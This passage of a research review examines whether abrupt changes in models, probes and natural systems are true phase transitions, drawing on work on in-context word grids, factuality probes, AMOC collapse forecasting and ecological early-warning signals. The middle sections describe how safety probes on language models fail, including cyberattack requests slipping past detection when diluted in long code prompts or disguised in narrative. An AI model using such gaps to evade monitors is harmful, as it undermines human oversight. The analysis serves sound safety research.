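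These results show that a model can predict behavior beyond a transition absent from its training data if its structure matches the rules that hold on both sides. The researchers assumed that the control parameter enters the equations in a simple way and affects few interactions. The experiments do not test critical fluctuations, because systems with a few variables have no diverging correlation length.

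### Training on both phases

One reply is that the problem disappears if the training data include both phases. In *Deep Learning Surrogates for Emulating Stochastic Climate Tipping Dynamics*, for example, Hillier, Sleeman and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate simplified models of ocean circulation, which can collapse when too much fresh water enters the North Atlantic. For the simpler model, half of the 6,000 training simulations contained a collapse, and the network correctly predicted whether one would occur in 395 of 401 new simulations.

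For a more detailed ocean model, the network identified 97.7% of Atlantic collapses. The correlation between predicted and true collapse times was 0.93 when the network was given the future inflow of fresh water and 0.86 when it was not. Only about 1.5% of randomly chosen simulations contain a collapse, but every simulation in this second training set did. The researchers could correct this imbalance because they knew what a collapse looked like and could generate as many as they needed.

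Training on examples from both phases may not be enough if something else changes. Cybiński, Płodzień and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing out-of-distribution generalization of neural networks*, trained 100 networks to distinguish two topological phases of a chain of quantum particles. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. The training data contained equal numbers of examples from each phase. All the networks reached about 100% accuracy on this data, and they averaged more than 95% on new examples from the same kind of chain.

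Cybiński and colleagues then added disorder, so that the links along the chain varied randomly in strength. Only 5 of the 100 networks still reproduced the map of the two phases, with an average accuracy of 84%. The other 95 averaged 55%, barely better than guessing. Adding slightly disordered chains to the training data raised the number of successful networks from 5 to 22. Accuracy on clean chains did not predict which networks would succeed, and was slightly higher on average for those that failed.

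## Abrupt changes of features inside language models

The experiments described so far mostly used physical systems with known phases, such as magnets and convecting fluids. Nobody has mapped the phases of ordinary text, if it has any. But researchers can vary the text they give to a language model and check whether its features change gradually or suddenly.

In these experiments, the model is already trained and its weights stay fixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses sudden changes that also occur during training. Those changes concern how a feature forms, whereas a distribution shift tests whether an existing feature keeps working.

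### Four tests for a transition

People often call any sudden change in a language model a phase transition. In physics, the term implies more than a sudden change, and we can turn its implications into four tests.

1. Someone can vary a single control parameter, such as temperature, while everything else stays the same.
2. As the control parameter changes, the measured quantity jumps, or its slope does.
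3. Fluctuations grow near the transition. At a first-order transition, repeated measurements may instead split into two groups, one for each phase.
4. The change becomes sharper as the system grows.

The last two tests matter most, because many smooth curves would seem to pass the first two if measured at only a few points. The fourth test also requires a definition of size. A magnet's size is its number of spins, but there is no agreed definition for a language model, where size could mean the length of the text, the number of items in the task or the width of the network.

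### Familiar words on an invented grid

The most detailed candidate for a transition comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. They then took a random walk between neighboring words and gave the resulting list to Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model, without describing the grid.

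Any neighbor of the current word is a good prediction for the next one, so accuracy here is the total probability that the model assigns to those neighbors. Spreading the probability evenly over all 16 words would score just under 20%. With about 1,000 words of context, the model reaches about 90%.

Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over the last 50 words of the text, then used principal component analysis to plot the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough context, the 16 averages formed a recognizable grid. In a similar experiment with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their meanings would suggest. In a later layer, they were on opposite sides of the ring, matching their positions in the invented graph.

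They measured the match between features and graph with a quantity called the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and the sum runs over linked pairs of words. Suppose four words form a chain, apple–car–bird–water, and each word's feature is a single number. The values 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order, give an energy of 3. Swapping the values for "car" and "bird" raises the energy to 9, because two of the three linked pairs are now farther apart.

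The energy would be zero if all the words had the same feature. Park and colleagues proved that if we exclude this case, plotting the lowest-energy features along their main directions draws the graph. The model's features matched this prediction closely for grids and rings, with cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), but less closely for hexagonal lattices, at about 0.75.

Park and colleagues suggest that the model in effect minimizes this energy as it processes context. The energy did fall with more context, and it reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. However, their account describes the result without identifying what in the network lowers the energy.

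The new features also don't have to replace the old ones. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the usual weekly cycle remained in the two main directions, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, the model's predictions came to follow the scrambled order. A probe for the usual order might therefore have kept working even though the model's behavior had changed.

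### The transition point and graph size

Accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster when plotted against the logarithm of the context length. Park and colleagues fitted two straight lines to each curve and took the point where they met as the transition. The transition came later for larger graphs, and the context length at which it occurred followed a power law in graph size.

Park and colleagues compared this change to percolation. In bond percolation, one starts with isolated nodes and adds links between neighbors at random. On a very large square grid, a connected cluster that spans the grid appears once about half of the possible links are present. By analogy, the features might come to reflect the graph once the links in the text connect most of the words. They call the analogy "still loose" because their graphs are small and a proper test would need graph sizes that differ at least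 a hundredfold.

A moving transition point is weak evidence in any case. One of their own baselines, which simply copies from the text, shows why. It assumes that the model succeeds if a word has already appeared in the context, which for a graph of n words and a context of length l has probability

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

For 50 words, this probability reaches 10% after about 5 words of context and 90% after about 114. For 5,000 words, it reaches those levels after about 530 and 11,500. The context needed grows in proportion to n, which is a power law, but reaching 90% takes about 22 times as much context as reaching 10% in both cases, so the curve shifts without becoming sharper. No transition is involved, although two straight lines fitted to the curve would still meet at a point.

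The model's accuracy on a ring of 50 words and a grid of 25 did not follow this baseline, so something else must affect the shape of the curve. The published results do not establish whether accuracy rises more sharply on larger rings or grids. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeated the task with models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters, but only on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 grids, which is too narrow a range of sizes to tell.

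The percolation analogy has another difficulty. Each step of a random walk starts where the previous step ended, so the links in the text always form a single connected piece that only gets larger. For the rings, Park and colleagues used random pairs of neighbors, which can form separate pieces. But removing even a small fraction of the links from a very large ring breaks it into many pieces, so a ring has no percolation threshold until every link is included. The analogy could still work if the model registers only some of the links in the text, but testing this would need a separate experiment.

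### Copying as a rival explanation

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposes that the model mostly copies words from earlier in the text. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's activations. Induction heads then use this information to find the word that followed the current word last time. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the circuit predicts "bird" when "apple" appears again. Every step in the walk leads to a neighbor, so the copied word is always a valid answer.

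Arditi tested this by switching off attention heads in the same model. Accuracy fell from about 90% to 40% without the 32 strongest induction heads, to 30% without the 32 strongest previous-token heads, and to about 85% without 32 random heads. The grid of features was still there after the induction heads were switched off, but not after the previous-token heads were.

Arditi also showed that a grid can appear without any learning. Arditi assigned a random vector to each of 16 words, then added to each vector the average of its neighbors' vectors. One round of this mixing was enough to make the grid appear in the two main directions. Previous-token heads do something similar, because the preceding word in a walk is always a neighbor, so on this account the grid is a by-product of copying.

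Arditi acknowledges that the account does not yet explain why the grid appears late. Previous-token heads work from the start of the text. More averaging in longer texts cannot explain the delay either, because the plots by Park and colleagues use at most the last 50 words, however long the text is.

There is also evidence that the grid contributes to the predictions. Park and colleagues changed a word's position along the three main directions to match another word's, and the model then assigned 65% of its probability to the second word's neighbors, compared with 16% without the change. jackransome's replication, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the three directions that contained the grid, which reduced accuracy from 89% to 70%. Removing three random directions had no effect, but this is a weak control, because three random directions out of 4,096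 contain very little of the activations. The grid directions also help distinguish the words, so removing them could reduce accuracy for that reason alone.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (*Belief or Circuitry?*, 2026) mixed walks from two graphs and found that the model represented both graphs at once, in separate sets of directions. They conclude that the model infers structure and copies in parallel. But Lepori and colleagues (*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, 2026) found that models often could not apply features learned in context flexibly to other tasks, and that some of these features formed early in the text and then degraded.

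If the model answers mostly by copying, its accuracy should improve as more of the graph's links appear in the text. Accuracy could rise quickly without the kind of interaction between many parts that produces a transition in a magnet.

### A factuality direction that reverses

In the grid experiments, new features form as the model reads. The opposite case, in which a feature that used to work stops working, matters more to anyone who relies on a probe. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an example.

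Researchers gave Gemma 3, a language model with 27 billion parameters, yes-or-no questions, each with both the true and the false answer. They trained a probe on the model's activations to distinguish the true answers from the false ones, then inserted a conversation before each question and applied the same probe. The margin is the probe's score for the true answer minus its score for the false one, so it is positive when the probe is right.

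In a first trial, the user told the model that it was "opposite day" and to answer every question wrongly. The margin reversed within a few turns. An obvious explanation is that the probe had learned which answer was expected of the model instead of which was true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the same problem in probes for deception. If the true answer and the expected answer coincide in every training example, the data cannot determine which one the probe tracks.

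Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, which forced the probe to separate the two. They then tested it on longer conversations, including one in which the model appeared to claim consciousness and another in which it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation. The accuracy of the model's own answers also fell, from 78% to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

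The reversal seems to depend on the role the model is playing. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story on a similar theme had much less effect. So the better probe may have learned another correlate of truth, such as what the current character would treat as true.

Nothing the researchers tried fully repaired the probe. Adding a final exchange in which the model criticized its earlier answers moved the chakra margin back toward the correct side, but not above zero. The earlier conversation is still part of the input, so the settings are different. This distinguishes the effect from hysteresis in physics, where the same settings can produce different states.

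The number of turns is also a poor control parameter, since each turn adds new content as well as length. The reversal was clear in the models with 27 and 12 billion parameters and nearly absent in the one with 4 billion. This is a difference in the size of the effect, not its sharpness, and it may have arisen because the smallest model followed the conversation less well.

Of the four kinds of failure in physics, this most resembles a change of variables between phases. The old direction still exists, but it no longer tracks the property it was named for. A similar failure can occur without a transition, as it did with the snow detector.

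### Probes that miss attacks in long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a more practical failure caused by averaging. The team trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe scored every token and averaged the scores. It missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones, where large amounts of ordinary computer code surrounded the request.

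The cause is dilution. Suppose a request contains 100 tokens that each score +5, and every token of harmless code scores −1. The average over a prompt of n tokens is then (600 − n)/n, which falls smoothly from 0.2 at 500 tokens to −0.14 at 700. If the threshold is zero, the probe detects every such attack in prompts below 600 tokens and none above. A researcher who recorded only the share of attacks detected would see it drop abruptly from 100% to zero, although the average score changes gradually.

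This failure is nearly the opposite of the one in a critical magnet, because the average becomes steadier as the prompt grows but hides a small region that matters.

Changing how the probe combined the scores fixed most of the problem. The researchers' preferred design takes a weighted average of the scores in every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Trained only on short prompts, it missed 3% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. One probe that kept only the highest-scoring tokens missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

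Another repair was to train on long prompts. A probe that learned which tokens to weight most heavily missed 88% of long attacks without this training and 1.3% with it, but the training cost 22 times as much. Neither repair worked for every shift. The preferred design still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised within a narrative.

Kramár and colleagues compared short prompts with very long ones and did not report results for lengths in between. If dilution is the cause, detection should fail at different lengths for different attacks, depending on how long and how obvious each request is, so the overall detection rate should decline gradually.

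### New languages, combinations and wording

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that probes built on sparse-autoencoder features often did worse on shifted data than ordinary probes trained directly on the activations. They tested the probes on eight datasets in which they changed the language, altered names or used unusually difficult examples. Sparse autoencoders might be expected to do better, because each of their features is supposed to correspond to a recognizable property.

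One feature detected the phrase "living room". The researchers measured its performance as the probability that it scores a text with the phrase higher than one without it, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The probability was 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all, so it was detecting the English words.

An attempt to repair three of the probes removed features that another language model judged irrelevant. This raised the score on two of the tasks by 0.02 and 0.05, far less than the shift had lowered it. Most of the loss therefore came from features that looked relevant but did not transfer.

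Interpretability tools can also fail on new combinations of familiar properties. In an example from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), property 1 always occurs with property 2 in the training data, so a probe for property 1 can succeed by detecting property 2. It then fails when property 1 occurs with property 3 instead. Sparse autoencoders also failed to recover the properties in this example. Sparse coding, which searches separately for the few properties that best explain each input, did recover them, so the information was still in the activations.

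Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, came closest to changing the data gradually. They altered true and false statements with typos, odd punctuation and unusual word order, and measured each version's perplexity, which is higher when the text is less predictable to the model. They trained a new probe on every altered version, so any drop in performance could not be due to using a probe trained only on the original statements.

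For simple statements, the probes for one Llama model initially scored at least 0.96 on the same scale. The scores then fell gradually as perplexity rose, with no reported jump. They fell most steeply in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and barely fell in a Gemma model with 4 billion. The researchers summarized each decline with a straight line, and this method would not reveal a small kink.

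Perplexity is also an imperfect control parameter. Translating the statements into French or Spanish hardly changed perplexity but sharply reduced the scores. Two versions with nearly the same perplexity can therefore give very different results, whereas two large magnets of the same material have the same phase diagram in temperature and field.

Some probes keep working when the data shifts. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes that detect when a model has confused which fact in a text belongs to which entity. Without retraining, the probes still detected this confusion better than the model's own confidence did in all six models, whether the researchers changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering information.

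### Which tests the experiments ran

None of these experiments ran all four tests.

| Case | Control parameter | Jump or kink | Growing fluctuations | Sharpening with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words on a grid | Context length | Kink from a two-line fit | Not tested | Transition point moves; sharpness not tested |
| Factuality in conversation | Turns, but their content also changes | Reversal within a few turns | Not tested | Larger effect in larger models; sharpness not tested |
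| Attacks in long prompts | Prompt length, at two extremes | Large drop; shape unknown | Not tested | Not tested |
| "Living room" feature | None; language changes all at once | Large drop; shape unknown | Not tested | Not tested |
| Truth in unusual wording | Perplexity, except for translation | Gradual decline | Not tested | Steepest in the largest model; sharpness not tested |

The word grids are the strongest candidate for a phase transition, but this evidence doesn't show that any of the cases is one. Simple accumulation of evidence can also produce a steep change. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) modeled a language model's choice between two behaviors by adding up evidence from the examples in its context. The predicted switching points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones.

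Suppose the natural log of the odds of a new behavior starts at −10 and each example adds 0.5. The new behavior has a probability of 12% after 16 examples and 88% after 24. A chart of the results would have two clear regions with a narrow boundary between them, even though every example had the same effect on the log odds.

A demanding measure of success can have a similar effect. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) maps where AI agents begin to fail as a task involves more interdependent facts, and locates a boundary on the grid of tested settings. Suppose an agent handles each fact correctly 98% of the time, however many facts there are, and one error makes the whole task fail. It then succeeds 82% of the time with 10 facts and 13% with 100.

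Researchers could run both missing tests on the word grids. To test for sharpening, they could use grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50, a hundredfold range in the number of words, and plot accuracy against context length divided by the length at the transition. The case for a transition would be stronger if the curves became steadily steeper as the grids grew, but if the curves coincided, the change would not be getting sharper.

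Researchers could test for fluctuations by repeating each experiment with many random walks and measuring how much accuracy varies at a given context length. A peak in the variance would not be enough to show a critical point, because one also appears if separate walks switch from low to high accuracy at slightly different context lengths. Comparing grids of different sizes would be more useful. As the number of words grows, the variance should shrink much more slowly near a critical point than it would if each word contributed independently to the average accuracy.

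## Warning signals before a transition, and their record

For about two decades, researchers in ecology and climate science have looked for signs that a lake, a forest or an ocean current is about to change state. They rarely have reliable equations for the whole system and often have only one long record of one quantity, so they look for changes in how that quantity fluctuates. Their methods have the longest track record for detecting that a macro-variable is about to stop behaving as it used to.

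### Two signals from one noisy variable

Suppose a variable x fluctuates around a steady value μ. Random disturbances push it away, and the system pulls it back at a rate λ, the recovery rate:

dx = −λ(x − μ) dt + σ dW

The last term is random noise of strength σ. In a short time dt, the noise adds σ² dt to the variance V of x. The pull multiplies the deviation x − μ by 1 − λ dt, which removes 2λV dt. V stops changing when the two amounts are equal, so

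V = σ²/(2λ)

The correlation between successive observations depends only on the pull, because later noise is independent of the present deviation. On average, a deviation shrinks to e^(−λ) times its size in one unit of time, so observations one unit apart have a correlation of e^(−λ).

With σ = 1, lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 raises the variance from 0.5 to 5 and the correlation from 0.37 to 0.90. Researchers usually calculate both quantities in a sliding window along the record and check whether they rise.

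A rising variance can be misleading, since doubling σ² doubles V even if λ stays the same. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) warn in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* that a more variable climate or a change of measuring instrument could cause false alarms in this way. The correlation does not depend on σ, but its rise takes longer to detect. In an example in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023), 50 years of monthly data are enough to detect a rise in the variance, but detecting a rise in the correlation requires about 75 years.

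### Why recovery slows at a fold

At a fold bifurcation, a stable state and an unstable state merge and disappear. The simplest equation with a fold is

dx/dt = a − x²

where a is the control parameter. When a is positive, x = √a is stable and x = −√a is unstable. A system that starts above −√a moves to √a, and one that starts below it runs away. Small deviations from the stable state shrink at the rate λ = 2√a. As a falls to zero, the two states merge and λ goes to zero with them. Once a is negative, nothing holds x in place, and it moves to whatever distant state the full system has.

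The warning comes late because λ is proportional to the square root of a. The variance doubles only after a has covered three quarters of the distance to the fold, and λ falls to a tenth of its starting value only after a has covered 99% of it. But λ² = 4a is proportional to the remaining distance, so if a falls steadily, one can estimate the date of the transition by plotting λ² against time and extending a straight line to zero.

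Spatial correlation is another signal. If neighboring places exchange heat, water or seeds, a disturbance spreads as it decays. With a diffusion coefficient D, it travels a distance of about √(D/λ), so a tenfold fall in λ makes the correlation length about three times longer. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes note that a single snapshot of a landscape may be enough to measure such patterns, which helps where no long record exists.

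### Critical transitions and critical points

Ecologists and climate scientists call the jump at a fold a critical transition, but it is not a critical point in the physicist's sense. Hagstrom and Levin (2021), in *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions*, describe an apparent paradox in which the jump and hysteresis resemble a first-order transition, while the slow recovery and growing correlations are features of continuous transitions. In equilibrium, a first-order transition gives no warning.

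A very large Curie–Weiss magnet illustrates how these facts are related. Suppose its temperature is 20% below critical, most of its spins point down, and an experimenter slowly changes the field from downward to upward. The up phase becomes favored as the field passes zero, but λ is 0.38 there and nothing unusual happens to the fluctuations. The down phase survives until the field reaches 0.062, where it merges with an unstable state in a fold and λ goes to zero. Physicists call this limit the spinodal, and Hagstrom and Levin propose it as the physical counterpart of a critical transition.

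Many real materials never reach the spinodal, because thermal fluctuations first create an island of the new phase large enough to grow, as in the cold Ising grid. This is called nucleation, and it can happen while λ is still well above zero. Hagstrom and Levin expect spinodal warnings mainly in systems where thermal noise matters little, such as materials that accumulate damage under a load. There is some evidence that first-order transitions can still be detected. In *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (2022), neural networks trained on simulated first-order transitions in the Ising model performed about as well as networks trained on continuous ones.

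Slow recovery also does not indicate which state a system will enter next. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, describes simulations in which the Greenland ice sheet has four stable states, including one with only the northern part left and one with only the southern part left. The same warning could therefore precede a partial or a complete collapse.

### Abrupt changes without a warning

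Noise alone can push a system out of a stable state. For the fold equation with noise of strength σ, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give the average waiting time as

(π/√a) e^(8a^(3/2)/(3σ²))

With their estimate of σ² = 0.3 and time in years, this is about 340,000 years at a = 1.2 but 47 years at a = 0.4. If a stays constant, λ does too, so there is no trend to detect before a chance collapse. If a is falling, the system may well jump before it reaches the fold.

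Conditions can also change too fast for a system to keep up. Suppose they move the stable state at a steady speed r, and let y be the system's position measured relative to that moving background:

dy/dt = y² − 1 + r

If conditions stopped changing at any moment, r would be zero, the stable state would be at y = −1 and λ would be 2. The path contains no fold. Yet when r is greater than 1, the right side is positive for every y, so the system falls behind, passes the unstable state at y = +1 and does not return. Measurements made before the rapid change began would have shown only a healthy recovery rate. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) found that, in a simplified ocean model, the usual indicators also tended to give false alarms when the system kept up.

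A single large shock, such as a huge forest fire, comes without warning because the forest's earlier fluctuations did not cause it.

A system can lose stability while both signals fall, so researchers who test only for a rise would miss it. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe models in which worsening conditions make the range of safe states narrower and steeper instead of flatter, which speeds up recovery and lowers both signals.

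### Populations and lakes

A test of a warning signal is biased if it uses past cases chosen because they collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated populations that die out if they fall below a threshold. Conditions stayed constant, so no fold was approaching, but 266 populations collapsed by chance. Variance and correlation rose before many of these collapses, more often than in populations chosen regardless of whether they collapsed.

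To cross the threshold by chance, a population needs a quick series of losses. Such a series makes successive observations look alike and spreads them over a wide range, which raises both signals. Boettiger and Hastings point out that a population partway through such a decline still tends strongly to return to its usual size and will probably recover. So although these populations did collapse, most warnings of this kind would be false alarms.

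A method that fitted an explicit model of an approaching fold gave no false alarms in the 266 cases, but Boettiger and Hastings do not consider it immune to the bias. They recommend replicated experiments because these include the cases where no transition occurred. Researchers have run such experiments on laboratory populations and whole lakes.

The evidence from long-term monitoring is less encouraging. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, studied plant and animal plankton in nine lakes, giving 18 cases. Only four met their criteria for a critical transition. Several others changed abruptly without evidence of a fold, and the two kinds of plankton could change in different ways in the same lake.

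The best group of indicators combined several species and used all the data up to each date. With yearly data, its probability of classifying a case correctly was 71%, but the 95% credible interval was 47% to 87%, which includes chance. The traditional approach, which uses one species and a sliding window, scored 29%. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers removed trends and seasonal cycles. Each lake had between 9 and 30 years of data, so some failures may be due to short records rather than a flaw in the theory, but few managers have longer records.

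### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. It also carries salt north, which makes the water there dense enough to sink and keeps the circulation going. Fresh water from rain and melting ice can weaken this feedback enough to cause collapses like those Hillier and colleagues simulated.

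Continuous measurements of the AMOC began only in 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used sea-surface temperatures in part of the North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a substitute, corrected for global warming. They found that both variance and correlation had risen, fitted the fold model, and estimated with 95% confidence that the collapse would occur between 2037 and 2109. In their fitted model, a 50-year window can reveal the rising variance only from about 60 to about 20 years before the fold. After that, a chance collapse would probably come first.

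The interval is valid only if the temperatures track the circulation, the transition is a fold, and the control parameter approaches the fold at a steady rate. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues examined the first assumption in a 2023 paper on uncertainties in such temperature records. In 2024, they concluded that the uncertainties are too large to predict tipping times for major parts of the Earth system from historical data.

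Small errors in λ² can shift an extrapolated collapse date by decades or centuries. If λ² falls from 1 to 0.8 over 50 years, a straight line reaches zero 200 years later. If the second value is really 0.7, the line reaches zero after 117 years, and if it is 0.9, after 450. The extrapolation also depends on the type of transition. Lohmann describes simple AMOC models in which the circulation loses stability through a different bifurcation, where λ itself falls linearly. A straight line fitted to recent values of λ² would then predict collapse in about half the time that actually remains.

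Simulations have shown further problems with these signals. In *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025), extrapolation gave biased collapse dates even with thousands of simulated runs, and one measure of the flow gave no warning although the whole circulation collapsed. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) found that the usual signals in a detailed climate model depended on which stretch of the record was analyzed. *Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions* (Herrera-Marín, 2026) reports that variance and correlation fell before a collapse simulated with a model from the same family.

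The AMOC could still be approaching a tipping point even if the predicted date is doubtful. Van Westen and colleagues conclude that it is on course to tip, based on a different indicator, the fresh water it carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) also argues that it is nearing a tipping point. However, *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* cites newly identified mechanisms that should stabilize the circulation, and an assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that found no abrupt collapse this century in the models it reviewed. Those models agree that the AMOC will weaken until 2100, so the evidence for weakening is much stronger than the evidence for any particular date of collapse.

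Indicators designed for one system may do better than general ones. In a high-resolution ocean simulation, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, found that the Gulf Stream moved 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. Herrera-Marín's indicator, which tracks the circulation at different depths over long periods, gave a warning 77 years ahead in the simulation where the usual signals fell. It also gave warnings before all four additional collapses caused by changing conditions, but before none of the three caused by noise. The same timing rule failed in a blind test on the circulation's recovery, so Herrera-Marín presents the indicator as a measure of how close a transition is, not a prediction of when it will happen.

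### Trained detectors and other new methods

*Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (2021), by Thomas Bury and colleagues, uses a neural network trained on simulated records, some of which approach a bifurcation, instead of a statistic chosen in advance. Such a network can use patterns that variance and correlation leave out, but it learns them from the simulations, so it may fail on a system that behaves differently from the simulated ones.

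O'Brien and colleagues tested a detector of this type, EWSNet, on the lakes without adapting it to them. On monthly data it recognized 92% of the records that led to a critical transition, but it also gave alarms for 80% of those that did not. The study had 44 records that led to a transition and 242 that did not, so at these rates only about 17% of alarms would be correct, barely more than the 15% expected from random alarms. A version of EWSNet trained on rescaled data gave fewer false alarms but detected only 12% of transitions.

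Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, trained a network to detect flickering, in which noise makes a system jump back and forth between two stable states before it settles in the new one. They tested it on six simulated systems not used in training. For comparison, they simulated each system with a temporary increase in noise and no approaching transition. Variance barely distinguished the two situations, while the network did much better in all six systems. On real data, the network detected flickering in three records, two of them body temperatures of dormice entering hibernation, but missed it in two other dormouse records. The real records were too short for the network, so the researchers lengthened them by interpolation, which adds points but no information.

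Variance may still be useful if one looks at the shape of its rise. Near a bifurcation, it should grow faster and faster, as an inverse power of the remaining distance. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) describes a method that compares this curve with a straight line each time a new measurement arrives, and raises an alarm only if the curve fits clearly better three times in a row. The method detected 93% to 100% of approaching transitions in seven sets of simulations, and gave no false alarms in 100 runs of each of two models without a transition.

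In one of those two models, however, the variance rose linearly, which is the alternative the method tests against. Noise that grew at an increasing rate would be a harder test. The method was also much worse at locating the transition than at detecting it. Depending on the system, 21% to 91% of its estimates fell within a tolerance of 10% of the distance from the starting point. Masuda did not apply it to real data, because experimental evidence that variance diverges near tipping points is still limited.

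| Method | Data in the reported tests | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in a 50-year window (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen) | 150 years of monthly temperatures | Tested at the 95% confidence level, if the fold model holds |
| EWSNet (O'Brien and colleagues) | 9 to 30 years of plankton counts | 80% of monthly and 94% of yearly records without a critical transition |
| Flickering network (Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues) | 5,000 to 10,000 points per training record | No single rate given; far better than variance when only the noise changed |
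| Shape of the variance curve (Masuda) | 100 observations at each of up to 50 settings | 0 of 100 runs in each of two models |

All these methods need data from the right part of the system, and measuring every part may be impossible. Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, simulated networks of up to 217 oscillators that start to move in step once the coupling between them reaches a critical strength. By two measures of success, observing only three to five oscillators worked nearly as well as observing all of them. But the best choice depended on how each oscillator behaved at 90% of the critical coupling, so they first had to observe the whole network close to the transition.

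### How far ahead a warning works

*Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) measured how well extrapolating λ² predicts whether a transition will occur within a given time. It used a simple simulated system that met the theory's assumptions of weak noise, slow change and a single fold. The predictions were good shortly before the transition, but their skill fell quickly when they were made earlier or covered a longer period.

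More realistic simulations give the same result. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) analyzed 50,000 simulated collapses in which noise, fast change and an approaching bifurcation could all contribute. None of the usual indicators had any skill 200 years ahead. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) reported up to 250 years of warning in an earlier climate simulation, but this required about 550 years of monitoring.

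Past fluctuations contain no information about future decisions, so better statistics would not remove this limit entirely. When Ashwin and colleagues let the control parameter rise toward the fold and then turn back, the method correctly detected the loss of stability but predicted transitions that never happened. *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping* (2026) makes the same point about the AMOC, whose future depends partly on how much fresh water will enter the Atlantic.

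Prediction was hardest when one system's collapse triggered another's, as could happen if the melting Greenland ice sheet released enough fresh water to tip the AMOC. In simulations where a slower system strongly affected a faster one only while the slower one was collapsing, warnings for the faster system were no better than random guesses until that collapse had begun.

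## Looking for a critical regime inside a network

Ecologists often have only one noisy record of a lake. A researcher with access to a neural network can read every activation, for as many inputs as they like, but still has to work out what a change in those activations means. The input might be unfamiliar, the source of the data might be near a transition, or a feature might no longer track what it used to.

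Any of these can happen without the others. Swahili is unfamiliar input for a safety classifier trained only in English, even if the conversation is harmless. A grid at T_c is familiar input for a network trained on Ising grids at every temperature, although the magnet is critical. A snow detector no longer distinguishes wolves from huskies once someone photographs huskies in snow, although snow and huskies are both familiar and no transition has occurred.

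### Learning by confusion

Physicists can look for a transition without knowing the order parameter by training a classifier on labels that may be wrong. *Learning phase transitions by confusion* (van Nieuwenburg, Liu and Huber, 2016) introduced this method. Suppose samples are spread evenly across a control parameter from 0 to 10, with a phase boundary at 5 that the researcher doesn't know. The researcher guesses a boundary, labels samples below it "low" and those above it "high", and trains a network to predict the labels.

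If the guess is 5, the labels match the phases and the network can be right every time. If the guess is 2, samples from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 5 look alike but have different labels. The network is most accurate when it labels that whole phase "high", which is wrong for a fifth of all samples. A guess of 0 or 10 gives every sample the same label, so accuracy is again 100%. The graph of accuracy against the guess is therefore W-shaped, and its middle peak marks the transition. When van Nieuwenburg and colleagues used random data with no structure, the middle peak disappeared.

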